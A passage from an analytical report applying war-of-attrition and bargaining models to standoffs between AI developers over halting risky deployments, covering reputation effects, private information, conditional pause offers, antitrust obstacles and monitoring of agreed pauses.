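| 63% | 44% | 38% | 17% |
| 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

When the total risk is one third or less, nobody halts. Even the most fearful firm, which would lose 1 in a disaster, does at least as well by holding out against a rival that never gives way, because at a risk of one third, a two-thirds chance of gaining 0.5 offsets a one-third chance of losing 1. Strictly, this is no longer a standoff, since no firm would rather halt alone than see neither halt. Safety work that lowers the total risk from 100 to 33 per cent achieves little, because it removes the firms' reason to halt almost as fast as it removes the danger. Below one third, firms have already stopped halting, so every further reduction in the total risk lowers the chance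 of disaster by the same amount.

A weaker form of neutrality still holds. Two paths of risk with the same ceiling lead to disaster equally often, no matter how they spread the risk over time.

The proof also requires risk to grow smoothly, so that a firm can halt at any point. At the opposite extreme, both firms must decide at the same moment, and disaster is certain unless at least one halts. If both halt, each has an even chance of the prize. In the worked example, firms with costs above 0.5 now halt, so disaster happens only when both costs are below 0.5, or 25 per cent of the time. A single simultaneous decision is safer than smoothly rising risk in this example, because a firm cannot wait a little longer to see whether its rival gives way. Dixit and colleagues use daily steps, which lie somewhere between the two.

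### When waiting has other costs

The simplest model assumes that waiting does harm only through the risk of disaster. That is rarely true of real standoffs. In October 1962, according to Dixit and colleagues, the Soviets expected to finish installing their missiles in Cuba by mid-November. Kennedy had demanded that the missiles be removed but set no firm deadline, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned, "A plateau here is the most dangerous thing." If only the risk of war had mattered, a steady risk would have led to the same result as a rising one, just later. A plateau probably worried Bundy because the Soviets could use the time to finish the missiles.

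Suppose a firm also pays an amount k for each month that the standoff lasts. The condition for halting becomes

h·v = λ·c + k

After dividing by λ, the rate at which the rival must give way per unit of hazard, multiplied by v, is c + k/λ, so the hazard rate no longer cancels out. If risk grows more slowly, each unit of hazard takes longer and costs the firm more money, so the firm halts at a lower reading and the standoff is safer. With v = 1 and k = 0.05, a firm with c = 0.5 has a planned exposure of 0.58 when the hazard rate is 0.1 a month, and 0.41 when it is 0.05. If waiting earns the firm money, for example because it keeps selling its agent, k is negative and slowing the risk makes the standoff more dangerous.

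### News that arrives during the standoff

The neutrality result still holds after some kinds of news. Suppose a public test shows in the third month that the danger has doubled. Accumulated risk then grows twice as fast for both firms, but each can still halt at the level it had planned. The firms don't need to know in advance how the risk will change, as long as both see the current hazard rate and expect accumulated risk to grow without limit.

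News about the stakes is different. A court ruling that made developers liable for more of the harm would raise c, and frightened firms would halt at lower readings. Sorokin and Winter exclude private news as well, because parties who expect a better assessment of their own stakes may wait for it, which would be a different game from the one they model.

News can also favour one side over the other. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, gives the example of two ride-sharing companies in a price war. Both expect to lose money, but neither knows how market shares will move or how much capital it can raise. In his model, two players bear running costs until one surrenders. These costs depend on a publicly visible state, such as market share, that changes at random. A change that raises one player's costs lowers the other's.

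Gieczewski finds essentially one equilibrium. Each player surrenders when the state becomes bad enough for that player, and between the two thresholds lies a "disputed region" where both strictly prefer to fight on. To see why there is only one, suppose a second equilibrium had both thresholds shifted in the direction that is worse for the first player. At her new threshold, each moment of fighting would hurt her more, the trend would be no more favourable, and she would wait at least as long for her rival to give up. If she was only just willing to continue at the old threshold, she would not be willing to continue at the new one.

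The argument holds only if the state does not tend to return to the middle and if, at the extremes, one player either profits from fighting on or drives the other into bankruptcy. The first condition is doubtful for AI firms if, for example, customers return soon after a scandal.

The players in this model have no private information, so holding out reveals nothing to a rival. Each holds out because its luck may turn. Gieczewski notes that a credible release of company accounts could end a price war driven by private information, but would have no effect on one driven by shared uncertainty about the future. If AI developers are each waiting for the other to lose customers or run short of money, learning how much the other fears a catastrophe may do little to end the standoff.

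As the state changes ever more slowly, the player who has the larger prize or loses less by holding out wins immediately. Evenly matched players still fight for a while, but for less time on average than in the classic equilibrium where both give up at random times.

Gieczewski contrasts his model with that of Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in which changes in the state affect both players equally and everyone knows in advance who will quit first. A growing danger to the whole industry resembles their case, and a shift in market share resembles his. When he allows both kinds of change at once, either player may quit first.

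### Parties that choose how much risk to run

The political scientist Robert Powell studied nuclear crises in which states decide how far to escalate as well as when to give way. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), he modelled a crisis between two nuclear powers as a series of moves by states uncertain about each other's resolve, or willingness to risk war. He found that the less resolute state sometimes prevails, and that some states escalate more readily against a more resolute opponent. Earlier writers had generally concluded the opposite on both points. His 1988 paper on nuclear brinkmanship gives both sides private information.

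Kenkel and Schram (2024) show in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* that in all such "contests of nerves", the more resolute a party is, the greater the risks it takes and the better it does on average, whatever the order of moves and however much the parties bluff. This is compatible with Powell's finding because they compare a state with a less resolute version of itself, whereas Powell compared one state with its opponent.

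In their example, a defender can respond to a challenge in two ways. A mild response secures 0.4 of the disputed asset and carries a 5 per cent risk of war. A strong response secures 0.75 and carries a 20 per cent risk. The mild response is better if war is worth −2 to the defender, with an expected payoff of 0.28 against 0.20, but the strong response is better if war is worth only −1, with 0.40 against 0.33.

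Neutrality does not hold in this game. If both risks double, to 10 and 40 per cent, the resolute defender gets 0.26 from the mild response and 0.05 from the strong one, so it switches to the mild one (own arithmetic). If the two kinds of defender are equally common, the average risk of war after a challenge falls from 12.5 to 10 per cent, even though every step is more dangerous. The defender has only two options, and the riskier one also brings a larger share, so it cannot keep its exposure the same by stopping a little earlier.

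Powell returned to this link between risk and reward in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). Standard accounts of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role, largely by assumption, but leaders in some real crises had to choose between using more force and keeping the risk down. When Powell's model includes that trade-off, a challenger uses less military power if the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. Peter Schram's *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) applies a similar idea to military budgets. The risk that a conventional war turns nuclear by accident can lead a state to spend either more or less on conventional forces, partly because this risk already makes war less attractive to a challenger.

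Even the rule that bolder parties run greater risks can fail when the responses themselves lower the parties' payoffs. In a second example from Kenkel and Schram, war is worth −0.1 to the resolute defender and −0.3 to the other. The mild response lowers the resolute defender's payoff by 0.1 and the other's by 0.45, while the strong response lowers them by 0.4 and 0.5. The resolute defender now chooses the mild response, and the less resolute one chooses the strong response, which carries four times the risk of war. Similarly, an AI developer with excellent engineers might have less to fear from an accident than its rival and still run its agents more carefully, because careful deployment is easier for it.

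## Parties that never give way, and parties unsure of their own stakes

In the worked example, disaster comes first 40 per cent of the time if both firms follow the same rule for halting. The concession condition does not require them to, because it determines how quickly each firm becomes willing to halt as hazard accumulates, but not how willing each firm is at the start.

When the firms know each other's costs, the standoff has more than one equilibrium. In one, both expect the first firm to halt at once and the second never to halt. The first then gains nothing by waiting and the second has no reason to halt, so both expectations come true. Swapping the firms' roles gives another equilibrium. In other equilibria, one firm halts at once with some probability, and if it doesn't, each firm halts at a random later time.

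*Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) showed that making costs private does not remove the ambiguity. In the worked example, let a be the cost at which the first firm halts when the accumulated hazard is H, and b the cost at which the second does. A first firm with cost a is on the point of halting only if the second gives way at rate a/v, so −b′/b = a/v. In the same way, −a′/a = b/v. Both a and b therefore fall at the same speed, a·b/v, and the gap k = a − b stays constant. The second firm halts at once if its cost is above 1 − k, and the first never halts if its cost is below k. Any gap from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium. The results for v = 1 are given below; these and the later calculations that use v and c are this report's own arithmetic.

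| Gap (k) | Chance that the second firm halts at once | Chance that the first firm would never halt | Chance that disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The two firms draw their costs from the same range, so the gap reflects only what each expects of the other. When the gap is 0.5, the first firm holds out forever if its cost is 0.4, while the second eventually gives in if its cost is 0.1. Even an arbitrary custom about who yields would therefore make the standoff safer, but each developer would want the custom to favour itself.

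### A rival that might never halt

Most models settle the matter by assuming a small chance that a party is a type that never concedes. A developer could be this type if its owner thinks the danger is imaginary and so sees no risk of catastrophe to weigh against the prize.

Suppose that, in the equilibrium with a gap of 0.5, each firm has a 1 per cent chance of being a type that never concedes. The first firm, whose cost is 0.4, had planned to wait forever because every rival would eventually halt. But now, after a certain point, every ordinary rival has halted, so a rival still running must be the type that never concedes. The first firm should then halt, since waiting brings danger and no prize. An ordinary rival that foresaw this would hold out slightly longer and win, so the original plans are no longer an equilibrium.

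The only plans that survive are those in which the ordinary versions of both firms run out of willingness to wait at the same moment. If the firms are otherwise alike and equally likely to be stubborn, they must follow the same rule. Sorokin and Winter use this method of letting the chance of stubbornness shrink to zero throughout, and credit it to Nalebuff and Riley. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) attributes the method's success to the fact that a player facing an uncompromising opponent always bears the losses from its own persistence.

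The method selects the even-handed equilibrium only because it treats both sides as equally likely to be stubborn. Nobody has measured how likely AI developers are to be stubborn, and rivals may well think some developers are more stubborn than others.

### Why it pays to look stubborn

An ordinary firm can imitate a stubborn one by not halting. Kreps and Wilson (1982) analysed a contest in which both sides build reputations this way, and Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, extended the idea to bargaining. In Abreu and Gul's model, two parties dividing a surplus begin with demands that add up to more than the surplus. Each has some chance of being obstinate, meaning that it always makes the same demand and never accepts less.

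If an ordinary party shows it is flexible, its opponent, who may still be obstinate, has no reason to soften. When the parties can make offers often, the flexible one gives in almost immediately, so any softening amounts to surrender and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition. Abreu and Gul show that who may make offers, and when, then has almost no effect on the outcome.

The parties in their model dislike delay because they are impatient. The argument also applies to a standoff, because the chance of surviving a hazard works like a discount factor. Suppose the prize is 10, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for one firm and 10 for the other. Both losses are public, and each firm has a 1 per cent chance of being a type that never concedes.

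1. As in the earlier case with known costs, the fearful firm wavers only if its calmer rival halts at a rate of 2 per unit of hazard. The calm firm wavers only if the fearful one halts at a rate of 1.
2. Each firm's reputation for stubbornness, the chance that it will never halt, grows as long as it keeps running. The growth rate equals its concession rate, because persistence is more telling if an ordinary firm would probably have given up.
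3. Starting from 1 per cent, the calm firm's reputation would reach certainty at an accumulated hazard of 2.3, and the fearful firm's at 4.6.
4. This mismatch cannot be part of an equilibrium. At 2.3, an ordinary fearful firm would realise that its rival will never halt, and would halt at once. The calm firm, expecting this, would not have halted just beforehand.
5. The fearful firm therefore has to start with a reputation of 10 per cent to reach certainty at 2.3 as well. It can do so only if firms like it halt at the very start with a probability of 90 per cent. Out of a hundred such firms, ninety halt immediately, and one of the ten that remain is stubborn.

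This resolves the oddity that the calmer firm gives way twice as often. It still gives way twice as often after the first moment, but nine times out of ten the fearful firm halts at the outset, which cuts the chance of disaster from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent. An ordinary calm firm can expect a payoff of 9 and the fearful one 0, even though neither is likely to be stubborn. If each firm has a one in ten thousand chance of being stubborn, the fearful firm halts immediately 99 per cent of the time.

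A stronger reputation for stubbornness can make up for greater fear. If its rival initially gave the fearful firm a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn, neither firm would have to halt at the start. A frightened developer therefore has a motive to look reckless before a standoff begins. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer found that when experimenters introduce stubborn players, laboratory subjects imitate them.

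Abreu and Gul also find that delay disappears as the chance that a party is obstinate goes to zero, provided the parties can choose among many possible demands. Developers in the simplest standoff have no such choice, because the prize is fixed. If both have a cost equal to the prize and an equal reputation, neither halts at the start, and disaster happens before either halts about a third of the time, however small the chance of obstinacy.

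### When everyone knows who is more afraid

Myatt reached a similar conclusion for players whose stakes are private. If each side has a tiny chance of fighting forever, the side that looks weaker almost always leaves instantly, even when it values the prize more. Myatt later showed that a small difference in perceived strength is enough, and that who looks weaker depends on the upper tails of beliefs about each player's valuation. In a standoff between AI developers, this means the firm that looks weaker is the one thought less likely to have extremely high stakes.

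Whether "almost always" holds depends on how small the chance of stubbornness is. Suppose the prize is 1, one firm's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0.1 and 1, and the other's anything between 0.2 and 1. The average costs are 0.55 and 0.6.

| Chance that each firm never concedes | Chance that the slightly more fearful firm halts at once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 35% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 71% |
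| 1 in 1,000,000 | 93% |

A 1 in 100 chance that an AI developer would never give way seems more plausible than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If so, a small, publicly known difference in how much the developers fear the risk would shift the odds of who halts first without settling the outcome.

Random changes in payoffs can also rule out a long contest between unequal players, even if neither is a type that never concedes. In *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022) find that if payoffs during the contest vary at random and the players would get different amounts for leaving, there is no equilibrium in which they randomize over when to leave. If either condition fails, such equilibria are possible again.

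These results explain why being openly cautious can put a developer at a disadvantage. In *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, Li (2023) studies players who each hope that someone else will provide a public good, which benefits everyone once anyone provides it. Ending the danger is such a good if one developer's halt is enough to end it. Suppose two players' values for the good lie in the same range, but others think the first player is more likely to have a high value. The second player expects the first to act soon and waits longer. The first player then has less to gain by waiting, so he acts earlier than the second would, even if their true values are identical.

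A developer that publishes its fears could put itself at a disadvantage. Its rivals would be slower to concede, so it would have to halt sooner than an equally worried firm that had kept quiet. Everyone outside the industry might welcome this, since the standoff ends sooner when it is obvious who will halt first, but the cautious developer would bear all the losses.

### When firms do not know their own stakes

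So far each firm has known its own prize and cost of catastrophe. In practice, a developer may have only a rough idea of how many customers it would lose by halting, or what they would be worth. Sorokin and Winter ask what happens if each side privately learns more about its own stakes without becoming more optimistic on average.

Suppose each firm loses 1 if disaster strikes, and the prize is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to each firm, independently. If neither firm knows its own value, both act as though the prize were worth 0.5, and disaster strikes before either halts 20 per cent of the time. If each firm learns its own value, three times out of four at least one finds the prize worthless and halts immediately. In the remaining quarter, both value it at 1, and disaster strikes before either halts a third of the time. The overall chance of disaster therefore falls to about 8 per cent.

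Each firm's planned exposure averages 0.5 with or without the information, so the firms have not become more cautious on average. Firms that find the prize valuable hold out longer, which offsets the earlier halts of firms that find it less valuable. But the standoff ends as soon as either firm halts, so the firm with less to gain determines its length.

This argument alone does not prove the general result, because every firm also adjusts its plan when the spread of possible rivals changes. Sorokin and Winter recalculate the equilibrium as information improves and find that the chance of resolution before disaster rises throughout. Both sides' expected payoffs also rise, partly because the side with more to gain prevails. In their example, the ratio of each side's benefit from prevailing to its loss from disaster is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum.

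| Maximum benefit | Chance of disaster if neither side knows its own benefit | Chance of disaster if each side knows its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 21% |
| 10 | 71% | 47% |

Raising the benefits themselves has the opposite effect, because parties with more to gain hold out longer. Growth in a developer's market therefore makes the standoff more dangerous, even though learning more about that market makes it safer on average.

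The theorem requires the two sides to start out alike, in addition to having independent benefits with an upper limit and receiving no private news during the standoff. The independence condition probably excludes much of what AI developers would most like to know, since both firms would learn about the same danger from a study of how often agents escape their limits.

### When only one side learns more

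If the sides start out alike, a small improvement in one side's information also makes disaster less likely. The initial reduction in risk is exactly half the reduction from improving both sides' information by the same amount. The proof covers only small improvements. Sorokin and Winter searched numerically and found no large improvement that made disaster more likely than at the start, but they have not ruled one out.

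When one side knows its own benefit less precisely than the other, even a slight improvement in its knowledge can make disaster more likely. Sorokin and Winter begin with two fully informed parties whose benefits are uniform between 0 and 1, then gradually make the first party less certain of its own benefit. The chance of peace starts at 87 per cent, dips, and then climbs to 99.9987 per cent. By then the first party nearly always estimates its benefit at close to one half, while the second may know that its own is almost 1. The first party therefore looks weaker and gives way almost immediately, as in Myatt's unequal contests. If it then learns a little more about its own benefit, the two sides become more evenly matched and the confrontation lasts longer.

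An adviser who helps one of two similar developers understand its own position probably makes the standoff safer, but the same advice could do harm if that developer was about to give way.

### Learning about costs instead of prizes

Learning about c does not necessarily help in the same way as learning about v, even though only the ratio v/c affects behaviour. A firm that is unsure of c, its cost of catastrophe, acts on v divided by its average estimate of c. When better information spreads the estimates of c further apart, the average of v/c rises, because halving c doubles the ratio while raising c by the same amount reduces it by only a third. The information therefore makes disaster less likely by clarifying the firm's stakes, but more likely by raising them on average.

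Suppose the prize is 0.5 and the average cost is 1. Each firm privately learns whether its own cost is high or low, and the two are equally likely.

| What each firm can learn about its cost | Average of v/c | Chance that a firm halts before disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.67 | 82% |
| 0.25 or 1.75 | 1.14 | 80% |
| 0.1 or 1.9 | 2.63 | 76% |

Learning their own costs makes firms safer rivals here, unless a firm might discover that its cost is less than about a quarter of the average. A developer that commissioned a study of its legal liability, and found that bankruptcy law would shield it from almost everything, would become a much more dangerous rival. In the original worked example, where costs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the prize is 1, information helps overall. Disaster comes first 40 per cent of the time, but would come first half the time if neither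 firm knew its own cost.

### Three or more developers

When one developer's halt ends the danger for everyone, Li's model fits the standoff closely, with the chance of disaster taking the place of impatience. A player's value for the public good corresponds to v + c, and what the player gives up to provide it corresponds to v. Li allows any number of players to differ in all these respects.

At most one player gives way at the very start, because if two were about to, each would rather wait a moment and let the other go first. At least two players have some chance of giving way from the beginning. The others may stay out entirely at first, however much they value the good, and join one at a time. Players who look more fearful, or who have less to lose by giving way, still tend to go earlier.

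Li finds that as the number of players grows, the losses from delay come to depend only on the highest value that any player could have. In a standoff, this means that the chance of disaster approaches v divided by v plus the highest possible c. In the worked example with v = 1, the chance rises from 40 per cent with two firms to 45 per cent with three, and approaches 50 per cent as more are added. If some firms could have costs as high as 9, the limit would be 10 per cent, because the most fearful firms that might exist determine how quickly all the others give way.

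In the worked example with three firms, better knowledge of one's own costs still lowers the chance of disaster, from 57 to 45 per cent. Sorokin and Winter's theorem covers only two parties, so this example does not establish a general result.

Bulow and Klemperer (1999) provide the standard analysis for contestants who start out alike when all but one developer must halt, as in the example of the faculty volunteers. When contestants are unequal, a small chance that one of them is stubborn may no longer determine who gives way. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* finds that, even with this chance, several equilibria remain when more than two players compete, whereas Li still finds essentially one when a single concession ends the game.

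A reputation for stubbornness can also lose its value when a developer faces different rivals in separate standoffs. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) extends Abreu and Gul's model to a central party in dispute with two others at once. Because everyone sees every concession, a central party that gives way in one dispute reveals that it is not obstinate and has to give way in the other immediately.

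Suppose the disputes are equally valuable, and the chance that a party never gives way is 5 per cent for the central party, 16 per cent for its stronger opponent and 4 per cent for the weaker one. If the disputes were separate and private, there would be a 20 per cent chance that the weaker opponent conceded to the central party at the start. When they are linked, the stronger opponent waits, so only the weaker one might give way. Because delay hurts the central party in both disputes, it keeps waiting only if the weaker opponent concedes at twice the usual rate. The weaker opponent's reputation for obstinacy therefore grows twice as fast, and the central party's lags behind. To catch up, the central party has to concede to both opponents at the start with a probability of about 38 per cent.

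The central party therefore does worse than in two separate disputes, and the weaker opponent does better. The stronger opponent also does worse, because in a separate dispute the central party would have conceded to it at once 69 per cent of the time. Linking the disputes has these effects only when at least one opponent is more likely to be obstinate than the central party. Otherwise, everyone does as well as in separate disputes.

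## Offers, conditional pauses and verification

In every standoff so far, a firm could only halt or hold out. Real developers can also make each other offers. The simplest is that both halt on the same day. In the worked example with a prize of 1, halting together gives each firm an even chance of the prize, which is worth 0.5. Holding out is worth less than that to every type of firm. Even one that would lose nothing in a disaster can expect only 0.40, because 60 per cent of the time disaster strikes before its rival gives way. (Calculations that put new numbers into a source's formulas are also own arithmetic.)

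If the prize is only 0.1, an even split gives each firm 0.05, and about one firm in six would expect to gain more from the standoff. These are the boldest firms, which count on a frightened rival to halt early.

Even when every firm prefers a joint halt, some may refuse it. If a rival believes that only a fearless firm would refuse, a firm can convince that rival it is fearless by refusing. The rival then halts at once, and the firm that refused gets 1 instead of the 0.5 it would have got from a joint halt. The offer works only if firms do not take a refusal as a sign of unusual boldness.

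A developer could also pay its rival to halt, or give up part of the prize. In an extension of his model, Gieczewski lets a player concede a share unilaterally, which can help if it weakens the opponent's incentive to fight more than the player's own. Suppose the prize is 10, each firm would lose 20 in a catastrophe, and one firm permanently gives up customers worth 4 to the other. The recipient now gains only 6 by outlasting its rival and has 24 to lose, so its ratio of prize to potential loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The giver's ratio falls only to 0.3, because it still has 20 to lose.

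Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) argue that private information need not prevent a settlement between states. If the dissatisfied state is patient enough, their model has equilibria in which the two sides reach a peaceful agreement through offers and counteroffers. They attribute war to private information combined with other factors, such as obstacles to quick counteroffers and tactics that lock a side into its position. AI developers face at least the obstacles to counteroffers, since their lawyers may not let them negotiate a halt at all.

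### Whether danger helps negotiators agree

In *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise*, Herrera, Macé and Núñez (2023) study "do-or-die" threats, such as refusing to extend the Brexit deadline or raise the American debt ceiling. In their model, two parties consider a randomly drawn deal each round. Every deal is worth a total of 2 to the pair, but the split varies. If both accept, the talks end. If either refuses, there is a small chance of a crisis that is worse for both than continued deadlock. If no crisis occurs, they consider a new deal in the next round.

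The table applies their formulas to a crisis in which each party loses 0.5. Each round of waiting reduces the value of a payoff by 1 per cent for a patient party and 50 per cent for an impatient one.

| Parties | Chance of a crisis after a refusal | Chance of agreement in each round | Chance that talks end in a crisis | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.91 |
| Patient | 1% | 15% | 5% | 0.87 |
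| Patient | 10% | 37% | 15% | 0.77 |
| Impatient | 0% | 62% | 0% | 0.76 |
| Impatient | 1% | 63% | 0.6% | 0.77 |
| Impatient | 10% | 70% | 4% | 0.79 |

The threat always makes agreement more likely in a given round and always brings some risk of a crisis. If p is the chance of agreement in each round, the average payoff is 1 − p + p², which falls until p reaches one half and then rises. A small threat therefore hurts the parties when they start out more likely to disagree than agree. Patient parties refuse many deals while they wait for a good one, and each refusal exposes them to that risk again.

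The party that would lose less in a crisis may still want the threat, because it can hold out for better terms. If two patient parties would lose 0.2 and 0.8 in a crisis, a 1 per cent threat raises the first party's expected payoff from 0.91 to 1.02 and lowers the second's to 0.72.

AI developers already face a danger, so they are choosing whether to reduce it while they talk. In the model, interim safety measures are worth adopting when the parties are far from agreement, although a developer with less to lose might resist them. Safer rounds make the parties choosier about which offers they accept, but not by enough to cancel the benefit, so the neutrality result does not carry over. However, Herrera and colleagues assume that each side knows how much a crisis would harm the other, so neither learns anything from a refusal. They also leave out harm to anyone outside the talks and treat any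 deal as final.

### Why giving in once can be expensive

In Hwang's model, one side makes an offer every period, forever, and the other accepts or vetoes it. Neither knows how much the other could give up. A veto leaves both with nothing for that period, which is the disaster in this model. The proposer practises brinkmanship by making a low offer that only a weak vetoer would accept.

Accepting a low offer reveals that a vetoer is weak. Suppose a weak vetoer would settle for 0, a tough one insists on 10, and there is a one in five chance that the proposer can offer 10. A weak vetoer that accepts a low opening offer will get 0 in every later period. If it refuses, the proposer takes it for tough, and it has a one in five chance of getting 10 each time. If all the later periods together matter as much to it as the present one, it will accept only an opening offer of at least 2. If they matter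 four times as much, the offer must be at least 8. If they matter five times as much, the offer must reach 10, which even a tough vetoer would accept, so the tactic no longer works.

Brinkmanship also needs a proposer who likes risk. In Hwang's numerical example, a proposer who is neutral about risk makes only safe offers.

A vetoer can protect itself by announcing a precondition, such as a union's refusal to hear any offer below $10 an hour. In the model, the vetoer can drop the precondition but cannot replace it with a lower one. Hwang reasons that a union that moved from $10 to $9 would show that its limits were negotiable. If the proposer can probably meet the precondition, every type of vetoer can set the same one and reveal nothing about itself.

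An AI developer that halts one product under pressure may invite demands to halt the next. This matters only if standoffs recur, which seems likely because developers keep releasing new AI systems. The model fits a government pressing a company better than it fits two rivals, because only one side in it makes demands. It also represents disaster as a bad period from which both sides recover. A real catastrophe could end the relationship, making a reputation for toughness useless.

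### Who stays at the negotiating table

In the worked example, the boldest firms hold out longest. *Dynamic Screening in International Crises* (Reich, 2025) reaches a different result by letting states start a war at any moment, as well as wait or concede. Waiting harms a state slightly for as long as it lasts, and conceding becomes more embarrassing as the crisis goes on.

Suppose a state gets 10 if its rival concedes, and each month of waiting lowers its payoff by 0.6. For a state that values war at 4, a concession is worth 6 more than war, so it should wait if the monthly chance of a concession is at least 10 per cent. For a state that values war at 7, a concession is worth only 3 more, so the chance must be at least 20 per cent. The more resolved state therefore gives up on diplomacy sooner. The least resolved states also stop negotiating early, but they do so by conceding, because a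 resolved rival might attack before they can back down. Moderately resolved states therefore negotiate longest.

Each side gradually learns that the other is moderately resolute. If neither wants to fight or face the embarrassment of conceding, the crisis can last forever. PoliSciData's *How Moderately Resolute States Extract Concessions in Crises*, a summary of the article, adds that moderate states win more concessions because they give their rivals more time to concede.

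This is hard to apply to AI because a developer has no equivalent of war. The closest might be to abandon talks and spend everything on reaching the next system first. If that option were attractive enough, the developer most confident of winning would leave the talks first, and a developer that kept negotiating would look moderate rather than bold. But a developer that only wants to keep selling its present system can do so while it negotiates, so its willingness to keep talking reveals much less.

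### Promising to pause if others do

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might soon be able to build their own successors. If developers could verify that others had stopped, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as others at or near the frontier did the same. This describes what Anthropic expects it would do if verification were possible, so it is not a binding promise.

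A firm gives up almost nothing by making a conditional offer of this kind. It continues if the others do, and if they halt, it gets a joint halt, which it may prefer to the standoff anyway. In the worked example with a prize of 1, every type of firm has that preference and could make the offer sincerely, so others can't infer from the offer how much a firm fears disaster. An insincere firm could also make it, especially if it thought nobody would meet the condition.

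Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's statement came a week after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and that some observers suspected the company of trying to stir up publicity. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out the same timing to readers in China, where any global pause would also need support.

The offer is credible if the firm would still want to honour it after its rival had halted. In a standoff, by definition, the firm would rather keep running. With a prize of 10, honouring a joint halt is worth 5 and running alone is worth 10, so a penalty, a loss of reputation or a rival that restarts quickly would have to reduce the payoff from breaking the promise by more than 5. In a trust game the promise needs no such deterrent, because each firm prefers halting together to running alone. Anthropic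 seems to think the temptation is real, since it describes the incentive to defect quietly as "enormous".

If two firms each sincerely promise to halt deployment once the other has verifiably halted, both can keep their promises without ever halting. To halt together, they need a common date, or an outside body that accepts both commitments and then tells both to stop. Anthropic recognises part of this problem, and writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates.

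A pause becomes less likely as more developers have to agree to it. If four developers must all agree and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of a pause is 41 per cent. With eight developers, it is 17 per cent.

A conditional offer can still help the firm that makes it. As with Hwang's preconditions, a developer that has said it will halt only with others can refuse to halt alone without showing how frightened it is. The offer may also make it easier to back down later. *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game* models a dispute in which each player opens with a hawkish or dovish stance, which affects how much it loses by quitting. The dovish stance is better when a player gains little by winning relative to what it loses in the dispute. A developer that sees catastrophe as far worse than losing customers would be in that position.

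### Breaches and antitrust law

Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Outsiders may struggle even to detect that something is wrong, let alone prove that everyone has stopped. Rivals have verified limits on a technology under arms control treaties, but the company notes that those arrangements took decades to build. Fudenberg and Koh found that the motive to stop is also weaker when news of a halt arrives late.

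American developers may also break the law by agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

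The legal risk depends on how firms arrange the pause. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement is the riskiest version. The risk falls between these two if each company contracts separately with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

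An offer to pause needs commitments, a duty to notify rivals and penalties for leaving to be credible and effective, but these features would also help to prove an illegal agreement in court. A safety defence may fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but that the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages may still deter a company.

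Guidance from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the antitrust uncertainty. A law that required developers to stop at defined thresholds would largely remove it, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Such a law would also solve the problem of two developers who have each offered to pause but are waiting for the other to go first.

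### Why a pause gets harder to enforce

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreed pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind it can check on each other. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and their stocks of chips keep growing. A secret programme launched late in the pause can therefore catch up with the leader faster than one launched early, even though the gap in capability has not changed.

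In the main example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other fails to respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that discovers a breach in time restarts its own programme, and both then get 1.0.

1. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme, per month, and w the number of months in which a response would still be useful. The chance of exposure in time is 1 − e^(−mw).
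2. Cheating does not pay if 2.5 is at least as good as a gamble between 1.0 when exposed and 3.2 when not. This requires m·w to be at least 0.383, which means a 32 per cent chance of exposure.
3. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation and will pay no more than that for monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27 times m, so m can be at most 0.056.
4. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

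Gan equates w with the time the follower would need to catch up, and assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Monitoring rate needed (m) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

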